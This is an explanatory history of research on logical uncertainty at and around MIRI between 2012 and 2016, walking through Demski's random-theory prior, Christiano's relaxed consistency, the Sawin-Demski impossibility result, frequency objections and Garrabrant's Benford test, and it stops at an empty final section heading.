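# Logical uncertainty research at MIRI before logical induction, 2012 to 2016

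## Why does ordinary probability theory leave no room for doubt about unproven mathematics?

Logical uncertainty is doubt about a statement that one knows enough, in principle, to prove or disprove, but has not had the time or computing power to work out. The usual example is a distant digit of pi. The definition of pi determines the digit at position 10^100 (a one followed by a hundred zeros), but no computer can get that far. Most people, if pressed, would say that this digit has about a one in ten chance of being a 7. The digit is not random, as Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, and the claim that it is a 7 is simply true or false. The guess is still sensible, and someone who felt almost sure of a 9 but could give no reason would seem to be reasoning badly.

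Standard probability theory leaves no room for a sensible guess about unproven mathematics. Philosophers and statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1950. Between 2012 and 2016 it became a research topic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Researchers at or near MIRI tried to work out what probabilities a reasoner with limited computing power should give to mathematical statements that it cannot yet prove or refute.

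### From one in ten to certainty

Yuan states the usual requirements on probabilities as three rules. A tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", has probability 1. Equivalent statements have equal probabilities. For any two statements A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), so splitting a possibility into two cases leaves its total probability unchanged.

If A is a tautology, the splitting rule gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1. A contradiction is the negation of a tautology, so its probability is 0. Suppose A implies B. Then "A and not B" is a contradiction, so the splitting rule gives P(A) = P(A and B). Applied to B, the same rule gives P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A and B). So P(A) ≤ P(B), which means a conclusion is at least as probable as any statement that implies it.

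Ordinary probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it can be proved by calculating the digit from the axioms of arithmetic. Given those axioms, a provable claim follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim must therefore be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so the claim has probability 0. The probability cannot be one in ten in either case.

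The argument about pi applies to every theorem, so a reasoner who is certain of some axioms and obeys the three rules must be certain of everything those axioms prove, however long the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave a well-known argument in the 1930s against dropping any of these rules. Anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however the world turns out. But someone who gives an uncalculated digit a one-in-ten chance of being a 7 is open to a Dutch book too. Such a person regards 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and will buy or sell at that price. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if the digit is a 7 and gains 90 cents; otherwise the bookmaker sells the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. The digit is the same in every possible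 world, so the loss was certain from the start. The bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other party does not, and Ellery Eells complained in 1990, as Garrabrant and colleagues report, that this makes avoiding Dutch books an implausibly strong standard.

### Sentences, theories and priors

In later work on the problem, a "sentence" is a statement written in a formal language, so that a computer can check proofs of it. For example, "there is a number x such that x times x equals 9" becomes a sentence when put into symbols. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its axioms are simple (one says that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged), but its language can express claims about what any computer program does, such as that a certain program returns 0 when given the input 7. Questions about pi and software therefore both become questions about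 sentences of arithmetic.

A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that settles every sentence of the language as true or false. In a language with only two basic sentences, A and B, there are four complete theories: both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. Probabilities on sentences are coherent if they come from spreading a total weight of 1 over the complete theories and giving each sentence the combined weight of the theories in which it is true. If each of the four theories has weight 1/4, then P(A) and P(B) are both 1/2 and P(A and B) is 1/4. The logician Haim Gaifman worked out this notion in 1964, and it is equivalent to the three rules above.

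The starting weights are a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before observing or proving anything. Suppose someone proves that A implies B. This rules out the theory in which only A is true, and the other three share the weight equally, at a third each. P(A) falls from one half to one third, and P(B) rises to two thirds. We would like to learn about mathematics in general this way, but a coherent reasoner cannot, because it must give zero weight to the theory with the hidden contradiction before anyone has found the proof.

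Oddly, a coherent reasoner can still be unsure about questions that no calculation from the axioms could answer, but not about the digits of pi, which a long enough calculation would give. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable, including the one that expresses its own consistency. As Yuan explains, someone who believes the axioms can coherently be unsure of that sentence, and can update on coming to accept it.

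For any proposal meant to run on a computer, it matters whether the probabilities are computably approximable. A probability is computably approximable if a program can produce estimates that get ever closer to it, even if there is no way to tell how close the current estimate is. For example, to answer whether a given program ever stops, one can run it, answer "no" while it keeps going, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer is eventually right for every program, but while a program is still running, this procedure doesn't reveal whether the current "no" is final.

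### Attempts before 2012

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested another, and the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. Several of these proposals let a reasoner break the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) until somebody has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then, when one may suspect a connection but cannot prove it.

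For a long time philosophers put up with logical omniscience as an idealisation, a price worth paying for a good account of how people learn from observation. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, argued that it spoils that account too. Garber started from a puzzle raised by Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein supported the new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained a peculiarity in the orbit of Mercury which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Call the theory T and the old observation e. Since everyone already knew e, P(e) = 1, and so the probability of e given T is also 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

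P(T given e) = P(e given T) × P(T) / P(e) = P(T).

The observation adds nothing, although it plainly did raise Einstein's confidence.

Garber argued that Einstein had instead learned a logical fact, that T entails e. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as he wrote T down. Garber also thought it absurd to treat logical ignorance as more irrational than empirical ignorance. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

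David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, made the same point with numbers in the discussion of Yuan's essay. Suppose someone is 50% sure of a formula they have derived for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that setting the height to zero gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was bound to pass this test, and suppose there was a further 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway. The probability of passing was then 60%, so confidence in the formula should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Any mathematician would recognise this reasoning, but whether the formula passes can be proved or disproved, so a coherent reasoner could never have given passing a probability of 60%.

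Garber considered two repairs. The first treats coherence as a distant goal and lets people correct their probabilities as they discover proofs. Garber found that this gave too little guidance, because discovering that T entails e could then raise confidence in T, lower it or leave it unchanged. The second, which Garber developed, treats "T entails e" as a separate statement that one can doubt and later learn, like any other piece of evidence. Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's proposal.

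Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 and proposed requiring consistency only within a limited set of sentences, those the reasoner is actually considering. If the set contains A, B and "A and B", their probabilities must obey the usual rules. If A implies B only through a long proof whose steps lie outside the set, the reasoner may still give A a higher probability than B. This allows the one-in-ten guess about pi, but it also allows much worse guesses. Someone who considers only the ten possible values of a digit, and knows that exactly one is right, could give 91% to 9 and 1% to each of the others without any inconsistency in that set.

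### Soares and Fallenstein's black box

MIRI set out the problem in January 2015 in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, a report by its researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. It was mainly a survey and a case for working on the subject, with one minor technical result. According to its abstract, which MIRI included in its 9 January announcement, *New report*, there was not yet a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

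The central example is a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. A ball goes in at the top, passes through a very complicated contraption, and comes out of one of the output chutes. A person may be unsure which one because they do not know what is inside the box. Soares and Fallenstein call this environmental uncertainty, and probability theory handles it well. Another person may have the full plans and understand every lever, but still be unable to say where the ball will come out because tracing its path would take too long. That person is logically uncertain, and needs more time to think rather than more observations.

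When a reader asked what it could mean to know how a machine works but not what it will do, Soares gave the example of a program that searches all proofs shorter than 10^100 symbols for a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. A person can understand this program without being able to tell whether it will find a proof. One of the two outcomes is logically impossible, but a person who does not know which one has to take both seriously.

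Such cases suggest extending probability theory to cover logically impossible worlds. This raises two questions: what is a logically impossible possibility, and what prior should range over such possibilities? Soares and Fallenstein (2014) also pose both questions in MIRI's wider research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

In the literature, the standard possibilities for sentences of logic were Gaifman's complete theories. A limited reasoner cannot tell which sets of sentences are consistent, so Soares and Fallenstein suggest an approximation in which the reasoner keeps any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far and discards it once a contradiction is found. In the example above, "A true, B false" remains possible until someone proves that A implies B. In the black box example, a sentence of Peano arithmetic is true exactly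 if the ball comes out of the top chute, and the reasoner can treat both answers as possible until the calculation is done.

The choice of prior is harder, because everything the reasoner believes before finding a proof depends on it. Since Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences unsettled, many complete theories contain its axioms. The prior has to give these theories together a probability above zero, or the reasoner would rule out the axioms from the start. The prior should also be computably approximable, so that a real machine could start from a rough version and improve it. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with many good properties in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program can approximate it.

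Soares and Fallenstein wanted an answer because they expected advanced AI systems to reason under logical uncertainty. A system does this when it tries to determine where a plan will lead, what a program will do, or what a new observation implies, because it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. This matters especially when a system considers rewriting its own code, since it has the new program's code but must still judge how the program will behave. Soares and Fallenstein argue that before people rely on a system's judgments, they need to know what would make those judgments trustworthy.

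MIRI's researchers compare the situation with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because the moves in a game, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not necessarily follow from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description explains what practical chess programs approximate. MIRI hoped for a similar description of reasoning in general, so its researchers were willing to study methods far too slow to use.

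Advanced AI would almost certainly have to reason under logical uncertainty, but a theory about sentences of arithmetic may not be what its designers need. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure how well this setting captures the reasoning of a realistic system. They also granted that in many fields working applications came before the theory. They still argued for developing the theory early because mistakes by a very capable system could kill people.

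By then Demski, in 2012, and Paul Christiano, in 2014, had proposed priors with MIRI's problem in mind. Soares and Fallenstein considered neither fully satisfactory. They attributed part of the difficulty to the fact that nobody yet knew which properties a prior over sentences should have, or could have.

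## How did Demski and Christiano assign probabilities to unproven sentences?

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski, then at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, gave every sentence a probability by imagining a theory built at random, one sentence at a time. In 2014, Christiano instead asked which consistency requirements a limited reasoner could do without.

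Demski based his approach on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s using every program that could have printed the sequence so far, with more weight on short programs than long ones. The method could be applied to logic by numbering all sentences and letting the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true, but it doesn't account for what the bits mean. Even given that A is true and that A implies B, it would still assign some probability to "not B". Demski therefore drew sentences at random instead of programs, and required them to be logically consistent.

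### Drawing a theory at random

The procedure starts with an empty list and draws sentences at random forever. It adds each sentence to the list unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The probability P(S) is the chance that S ends up on the list.

The draws come from a simple grammar, which builds a sentence piece by piece with a fixed chance for each kind of piece. A long sentence needs more choices, so it comes up less often. For example, each symbol has a number, and Demski suggests generating it digit by digit, with a chance of 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. Symbol number 7 then has a chance of 1/121, and symbol number 777 a chance of 1/14,641.

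The list never ends, but any given sentence S is settled after finitely many draws. Each draw has some chance of producing S and some chance of producing "not S", and at least one of them can always be added to the list.

Demski proved that these probabilities obey four rules, adapted from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Brian Weatherson:

- P(A) = 0 if A is refutable.
- P(A) = 1 if A is provable.
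- P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B.
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

The first rule holds because the procedure discards contradictions. The second holds because a provable sentence never contradicts a consistent list, so the procedure adds it whenever it is drawn, and with unlimited draws it is eventually drawn. The third holds because once A is on the list, any sentence that contradicts B also contradicts A and is discarded, so B is eventually added too.

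For the fourth rule, Demski shows that "A or B" joins the list exactly when at least one of A and B does, and that "A and B" joins exactly when both do. Adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the lists that contain both sentences, and the term P(A and B) on the right accounts for the second count.

These rules make the prior coherent. The prior also gives every finite consistent theory a probability above zero, because its sentences might be the first ones drawn.

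### An example with five sentences

Suppose the only sentences that can be drawn are a, ¬a (not a), b, ¬b and a→b (if a then b), all equally likely. The sentence a→b is false only when a is true and b is false. Drawing a sentence that already follows from the list changes nothing, so only the other draws matter.

If a comes first, ¬a is ruled out. The next draw that makes a difference is equally likely to be b, ¬b or a→b. Either b or a→b makes b true, so b now has a chance of 2/3. If ¬a comes first, a→b is already true and b has a chance of 1/2. If a→b comes first, the next draw is equally likely to be a, ¬a, b or ¬b. Drawing a makes b true, drawing ¬a leaves b with a chance of 1/2, and drawing b or ¬b settles b directly, so b has a chance of (1 + 1/2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 5/8.

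| First sentence drawn | Chance of b | Chance of a→b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| ¬a | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| ¬b | 0 | 2/3 |
| a→b | 5/8 | 1 |
| Average | 67/120 (about 0.56) | 13/15 (about 0.87) |

The same calculation gives the weights of the four complete theories. "Both true" and "neither true" get 37/120 each, "only b true" gets 30/120, and "only a true" gets 16/120. The weights differ because the draw includes a→b, which rules out "only a true". The prior therefore depends on which sentences one draws and how often.

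A reasoner updates by Bayes' theorem. On learning a→b, the reasoner drops the case "only a true" and rescales the other three weights, so P(b) rises to 67/104, or about 0.64. This is slightly more than the 5/8 in the table because a→b can also join the list after the first draw.

### Approximating the prior

No computer can follow the procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a later post about priors of this kind, describes the exact version as relying on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. Demski's practical substitute searches for contradictions for a limited time and keeps raising the limit.

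To estimate P(S), the program keeps a time limit t and two counters, y and n, all starting at 1. In each round it begins a new list, draws sentences, and adds them to it. After every draw it spends time t looking for a contradiction in the list, and if it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. The round ends when the list contains S or "not S". The program adds 1 to y if the list contains S, or to n if it contains "not S", then raises t by 1 and starts the next round. Its current estimate is y/(y + n).

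Some early rounds will end with lists that contain a contradiction the search did not find in the time allowed. But every contradiction can be found in finite time, so the chance of missing one falls towards zero as t grows. The chance of drawing a consistent list does not fall towards zero, so rounds that end with consistent lists eventually far outnumber the others. Demski concludes that the estimate approaches P(S).

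Suppose S is refutable, but the program finds the refutation only once t reaches 1,000, and until then half the rounds end with S on the list. After 1,000 rounds, the estimate is about 0.5. After 100,000 rounds, y is still about 500, so the estimate has fallen to about 0.005. The output of the first 1,000 rounds gives no indication that the estimate will fall.

The second rule makes the finished prior logically omniscient. Once one adds the axioms of arithmetic, it assigns probability 0 or 1 to every statement about a particular digit of pi. Only the approximations to the prior assign such statements probabilities in between.

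Demski thought the approximations were a promising account of how people reason about conjectures. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find in the time available, the program treats the sentence like an unprovable one. It assigns the sentence a probability based on how well it fits the evidence, given the logical connections found so far. These probabilities may contradict each other for a while, as people's beliefs do. Demski quotes Gaifman's example of the 17th-century mathematician Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. It isn't, so this belief contradicted Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication.

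It is much less clear how well an approximation would do at any given time. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Hahn expected the prior to be hard to compute quickly and even harder to update quickly on new information. Workshop participants also found that the prior handles statements about frequencies badly, such as the statement that 90% of a long series of sentences are true. Demski, Fallenstein and a co-author later developed a version, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, that draws computer programs instead of sentences.

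Demski also left open how well the prior predicts sequences compared with methods like Solomonoff's. He conjectured that it would match a variant of Solomonoff's method in which programs may fill in the bits in any order, and programs that give two values for the same bit are discarded. "Match" means that neither method would need more than a fixed multiple of the evidence the other needs to reach the same conclusion.

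### Learning that something is always true

Demski also admitted that, under this prior, confidence in a general claim may not approach certainty as more of its instances turn out to be true, though one might want it to.

Let U be the claim that every number has some property F, and let I be the claim that the numbers from 0 to n all have it. U implies I, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(U given I) = P(U) / P(I).

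As n grows, I covers more instances and P(I) cannot rise, so confidence in U cannot fall. If P(U) is 0.1, confidence in U is 0.2 when P(I) is 0.5, and 0.8 when P(I) is 0.125. Confidence reaches 1 only if P(I) falls to P(U).

Under Demski's prior, P(I) may never fall that far, because a theory can imply every instance and also imply that U is false. Take a theory with four claims: 0 has a property G; if x has G, so does x + 1; everything with G has F; and something lacks F. It implies that 0, 1 and every other number one can name have F. The four claims are consistent because axioms of this kind cannot rule out objects other than 0, 1, 2 and so on. Demski's prior gives such theories some weight. If their total weight is 0.05, P(I) never falls below 0.15, and confidence in U never exceeds two thirds. Demski remarked that this fits the meaning of first-order logic, the kind of logic the prior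 uses, but seems undesirable in other cases.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, looked for priors that do reach certainty and imposed two conditions on them. The first, from Gaifman, makes the probability of a generalisation equal to the limit that P(I) approaches as n grows. This gives zero weight to theories like the one with four claims. The second, which they name after Antoine Augustin Cournot, gives possible sentences a probability above zero. Without it, a reasoner who started with P(U) = 0 could not come to believe U on any evidence.

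The two conditions conflict if "possible" covers every consistent sentence, since the conjunction of the four claims is consistent but the first condition gives it probability zero. Hutter and colleagues therefore defined "possible" more narrowly, counting a sentence as possible if it can be true in a world where every false generalisation has a counterexample that the language can name. The conditions are then compatible, and a general claim that starts with a probability above zero approaches certainty as its instances are confirmed. To build the prior, they spread weight over worlds of this kind and gave each sentence the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

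### Why no program can approximate Hutter's prior

Will Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski proved a theorem about such priors at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their note in December 2014. The theorem concerns Π1 and Π2 sentences. A Π1 sentence says that every number passes some test that a computer can carry out, for example that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence says that for every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes such a test. For example, the claim that a certain program stops on every input means that for every input x there is a step y by which the program has stopped.

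Suppose a program can approximate a reasoner's probabilities, the probabilities have certain plausible coherence properties, and the reasoner's confidence in any true Π1 sentence approaches 1 as it sees more examples. Sawin and Demski proved that for any positive threshold, such as one in a million, the reasoner's probability for some short true Π2 sentence will then fall below that threshold in the limit.

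Fully coherent probabilities must give some true Π2 sentences less than 1%. If a Π2 sentence is false, then for some x no y passes the test. This is a true Π1 sentence, so it gets probability 1, and the false Π2 sentence gets 0. Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence got at least 1%. A program could then answer "true" whenever its current estimate was above 0.5% and "false" otherwise. For each sentence, it would change its answer only finitely often and end up right. Logicians have shown that no such method works for whether programs stop on every input, though one does work for whether a program stops on a given input. The same argument applies to any other threshold above zero.

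In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no program can approximate a prior with all three of these features: a weak form of coherence, no extreme confidence without proof, and Gaifman's kind of learning from instances. Hutter and colleagues' prior has all three, so no program can approximate it. Demski's prior has the first two and a program can approximate it, so it must lack the third. A cleverer way of drawing sentences therefore could not remove the ceiling on its confidence in general claims. The logical induction algorithm also gives up the third feature.

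### Christiano's relaxed consistency

Paul Christiano was a student at the University of California, Berkeley, and a MIRI research associate when MIRI released the report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* in 2014. He had earlier worked with others on how far a probabilistic reasoner can define truth within its own language. The report offered an algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. The algorithm is tractable, meaning that it needs only a manageable amount of computing time.

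Christiano described the main technical difficulty as deciding how to relax logical consistency. A limited reasoner cannot respect every logical relation, but if it ignores them all, it can infer nothing, and evidence about one sentence will not affect any other. Garrabrant and colleagues count Christiano's report among the proposals that suspend the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B until the implication is proved. A reasoner may then assign 70% to A and 60% to B, but once it finds the proof, it must lower P(A), raise P(B), or do both.

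Hahn's note, which records joint work with Christiano and others, relaxes consistency much as Gaifman did in 2004. It applies the usual rules only within the finite set of sentences that a mathematician can keep in mind. For example, two equivalent sentences must have equal probabilities only if a proof of their equivalence uses only sentences in the set.

Many priors meet these conditions, so the workshop looked for more conditions. As the mathematician considers more sentences, the probabilities should settle on coherent values that do not depend on the order in which the sentences were added. A sentence k symbols long should get a probability of at least 2^−k (about one in a thousand for ten symbols), unless consistency forces its probability to be zero.

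At the workshop, Christiano suggested picking the prior that maximises something like entropy, with short sentences counting for more. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is highest when probabilities are spread evenly. His suggestion would rule out the lopsided guesses about a digit of pi that Gaifman's proposal allowed. If the sentences for the ten possible values are equally long, each gets a probability of 10%. Hahn presented the idea as promising but unfinished.

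Kramar's *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, a later paper that builds on Christiano's report, considers a reasoner that tracks a collection of sentences, which grows and shrinks over time. For 100 sentences there are 2^100 combinations of true and false, about 10^30, and no computer can store a probability for each. There are only 4,950 pairs of sentences, so recording how likely each pair is to be true together takes much less memory. The calculations can still be slow, because making the probabilities add up to 1 involves a sum over all the combinations. Kramar proposed estimating this sum with the Bethe partition function, an approximation already in wide practical use.

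In his report, Christiano also discusses how observations of the physical world can be evidence about mathematics. He treats a mathematical theory as hidden structure that constrains what people observe, much as a disease explains a set of symptoms. In Soares and Fallenstein's black box example, someone who has the box's full plans and sees the ball come out of the top chute learns that a certain sentence of arithmetic is true, without doing the calculation.

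Evidence of this kind can also support a whole theory. Suppose someone is 50% sure of some axioms that imply a particular experimental result, and would give that result an even chance if the axioms were false. If the prediction comes true, their confidence in the axioms rises to two thirds, and after five independent successes it reaches 32/33, or about 97%. They should then also be more confident of other things the axioms imply, including claims nobody could test directly. A coherent reasoner can also learn about axioms this way, but it must already know everything they predict.

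In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) grouped Demski's and Christiano's proposals together as methods whose probabilities satisfy more of the usual rules as computing time increases and become logically omniscient in the limit. They objected that this barely constrains the probabilities at any finite time. A program that gave 99% to every claim about a digit of pi until it had calculated the digit would also end up with the right answers.

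## Can a reasoner learn how often statements of one kind are true?

About a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s, which is a good reason to give a distant digit a one-in-ten chance of being a 7. Demski's prior, which draws sentences at random and keeps those that are consistent with one another, has trouble with reasoning from frequencies like this. Christiano raised the problem at MIRI's workshop in December 2013, and Hahn wrote it up.

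### The 90% objection

Let F be a property that none of the axioms mention. The statements F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on are then logically unrelated, and Demski's prior gives each a probability of 1/2. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the statements from F(1) to F(10^100) are true. The workshop's participants wanted the reasoner to give each statement a probability of about 0.9, unless logic required something else.

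Hahn worked out what happens when the procedure draws sentences with the 90% claim already on its list. At first, each statement is as likely to join the list as its negation. After about 2 × 10^99 statements, half have turned out false. The claim allows only these 10^99 exceptions, so the other 8 × 10^99 statements must be true. If statements came up in random order, each would have a 20% chance of being in the first group and an 80% chance of being in the second. Its probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as it should be.

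But short sentences tend to come up much sooner than long ones. F(1) is almost certainly in the first group, so its probability stays near 0.5. The same is true of F(c), where c is the last hundred digits of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π, rounded down. Most hundred-digit numbers have no description shorter than their digits, but this formula lets F(c) be written as a short sentence. A reasoner with Demski's prior would therefore expect about half of the easily described cases to be exceptions, although only a tenth of all cases are.

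In the online discussion of the workshop, a commenter replied that Hahn had not applied Bayes' theorem correctly. The right method is to run the procedure without the claim and then discard the results that violate it. Three unrelated statements a, b and c have eight equally likely combinations of true and false, and exactly one statement is true in three of these. A reasoner who learns that exactly one is true should therefore assign probability 1/3 to a, which matches the frequency. The same method gives 90% in the original example.

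Hahn answered that the procedure can also draw the statistical claim itself. Let q be the sentence "exactly one of a, b and c is true". Suppose a and q are short and b and c are long, so the procedure settles a first and q second, each by a fair coin flip.

| a | q | Chance | What follows for b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | both false |
| true | false | 1/4 | at least one true |
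| false | true | 1/4 | exactly one true |
| false | false | 1/4 | both true or both false |

A reasoner who learns q keeps only the two rows in which q is true. They are equally likely, so P(a given q) is 1/2 rather than 1/3, and b and c get 1/4 each. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem correctly and still favours the short sentence.

Hahn's answer matters even more for the original example. The chance that 10^100 fair coin flips come out exactly 90% heads has more than 10^99 zeros after the decimal point. So for almost every list that contains the 90% claim, the procedure must have drawn that claim, or something that implies it, before settling most of the individual statements. The commenter's calculation leaves these lists out.

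Demski was not sure the problem was serious. In Demski's view, the lists Hahn described, in which coin flips settle a vast number of simple cases, carry only a small part of the total weight. A theory in which F means "not divisible by 10" also makes 90% of the statements true, and it should carry far more weight because it is much simpler.

The discussion then turned to a sequence with no such rule, in which each statement has a 90% chance of being true and the reasoner has already checked many of them. Some theories can imitate a frequency. For example, if F(n) is true whenever at least one of two unrelated statements G(n) and H(n) is true, its chance of being true is 3/4, or 7/8 with a third such statement. Such theories would gain weight as observations accumulated, but the simplest cases might still end up closer to 50%. Nobody in the discussion calculated the size of the error.

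Hahn's note offers two ideas for a repair, besides Christiano's proposal about entropy. The more promising one is to condition instead on the claim that a statement drawn with the usual preference for short sentences has a 90% chance of being true. But the formal language cannot refer to that preference, so someone would have to add symbols for it. The other is to draw sentences in groups, since a sequence with a regular frequency has a shorter description than a list of its members.

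One participant called the general problem "specialisation", meaning the step from a known frequency to a single case. This step is especially awkward when the case belongs to two series with different frequencies. For example, a statement about a distant digit of pi may belong to a series in which 10% of statements are true and also to a smaller series in which 40% are, and a reasoner has to decide which figure to use.

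### The Benford test

Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he and Demski visited MIRI in August 2014. They had just given up on a prior they had devised, because learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B. At MIRI they discussed giving a distant digit of pi a one in ten chance of being 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant proposed a test of this ability to the study group he and Demski ran in Los Angeles.

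The test uses a sequence of numbers that grows very quickly. The first is 3^3, or 27, and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), that contains more than seven trillion 3s. Mathematicians write the nth number as 3↑ⁿ3, where each extra arrow stands for repeating the previous operation. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of even the third number.

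There is still a sensible probability that this digit is a 1. All the numbers in the sequence are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which gives the digit d a probability of log10(1 + 1/d). For a 1, this is log10(2), or about 0.301. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 start with a 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log10(2) as n grows.

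The algorithm has to answer within a time limit that depends on the sentence's position in a numbered list of all sentences. The limit can be very long, but the numbers in the sequence eventually exceed it, so the algorithm cannot calculate them in time. Garrabrant noted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, that one common approach instead assumes logical omniscience and studies only sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

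A programmer could pass the test by writing the number 0.301 into the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore defined a more general test, in which the algorithm must find the right frequency for every sequence that looks like the flips of a biased coin.

### Irreducible patterns

Half the statements in a sequence can be true without the sequence looking random. If the statements are alternately true and false, 50% is a poor probability to assign to each one, because a very short program can pick out the true ones. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p if no fast program can pick out a part of it where the fraction of true statements clearly differs from p.

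More exactly, the sequence consists of infinitely many sentences that are all provable or disprovable, and a fast program can recognise its members. Let W be any other fast program, K(W) its length in bits, and r the share of true sentences among the first m that W selects from the sequence. There must be a constant c such that, for every W and every m of at least 3,

|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

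The right-hand side shrinks as m grows, so the frequency in any selected part must approach p. With c = 1 and a program of 10 bits, r may differ from p by up to about 0.15 after 10,000 sentences and about 0.016 after a million. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will fit the data by luck. In the preprint, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a sequence of independent flips of a biased coin meets this condition with probability 1.

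### Finding the frequency

To find a probability for sentence number N, the algorithm tries the candidates 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also goes through all short programs that quickly accept N. Each of these programs represents a kind of sentence that includes sentence N.

For each pair of such programs, X and Y, the algorithm takes the earlier sentences that both accept and searches for a proof or disproof of each in turn. It stops at the first one it cannot settle in the time allowed. If it has settled m sentences and a share r of them are true, a candidate P gets a score equal to the larger of two numbers:

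K(X) and |r − P| × √m / (K(Y) × √(log log m)).

Low scores are better. X is a proposed reference class, and the first number penalises complicated ones. Y tests X by selecting sentences that might reveal a different frequency. For each P and Y, the algorithm uses the X that gives the lowest score. It then grades each P by the Y that gives the highest score, and outputs the P with the lowest grade.

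Suppose X has 20 bits, Y has 10 bits and r is 0.301. With 10,000 settled sentences, the candidates 0.301 and 0.5 both score 20, because the second number is small. With 100 million settled sentences, 0.301 still scores 20, but 0.5 scores about 117.

The proof that the algorithm passes the general test uses a fast program Z that recognises an irreducible pattern with probability p. If P is very close to p, the algorithm can choose Z as the reference class. The frequency in the overlap is then close to p for any challenge Y, so the score stays below some fixed limit. If P is not close to p, Z can serve as the challenge. Any X overlaps with Z in a part of the pattern, where the frequency also approaches p. The score therefore grows past the limit as evidence accumulates, unless X is so long that its length alone exceeds the limit. For large N, the algorithm can therefore choose only a P close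 to p.

The theorem covers every irreducible pattern, and Garrabrant and colleagues assume without proof that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form one. This seems likely, and they note that any other sequence that grows fast enough and follows Benford's law could be used instead.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, since it checks roughly N candidates against N values of X, N values of Y and N earlier sentences. Unlike Demski's prior, it also doesn't guarantee that its probabilities obey the usual rules of probability, even in the limit. It does learn theorems, but indirectly. If a sentence is provable, so is every version with an even number of "nots" in front of it. These versions form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the probabilities of the longer ones approach 1. Nobody had shown that the probabilities converge for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

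### Learning when the answers come late

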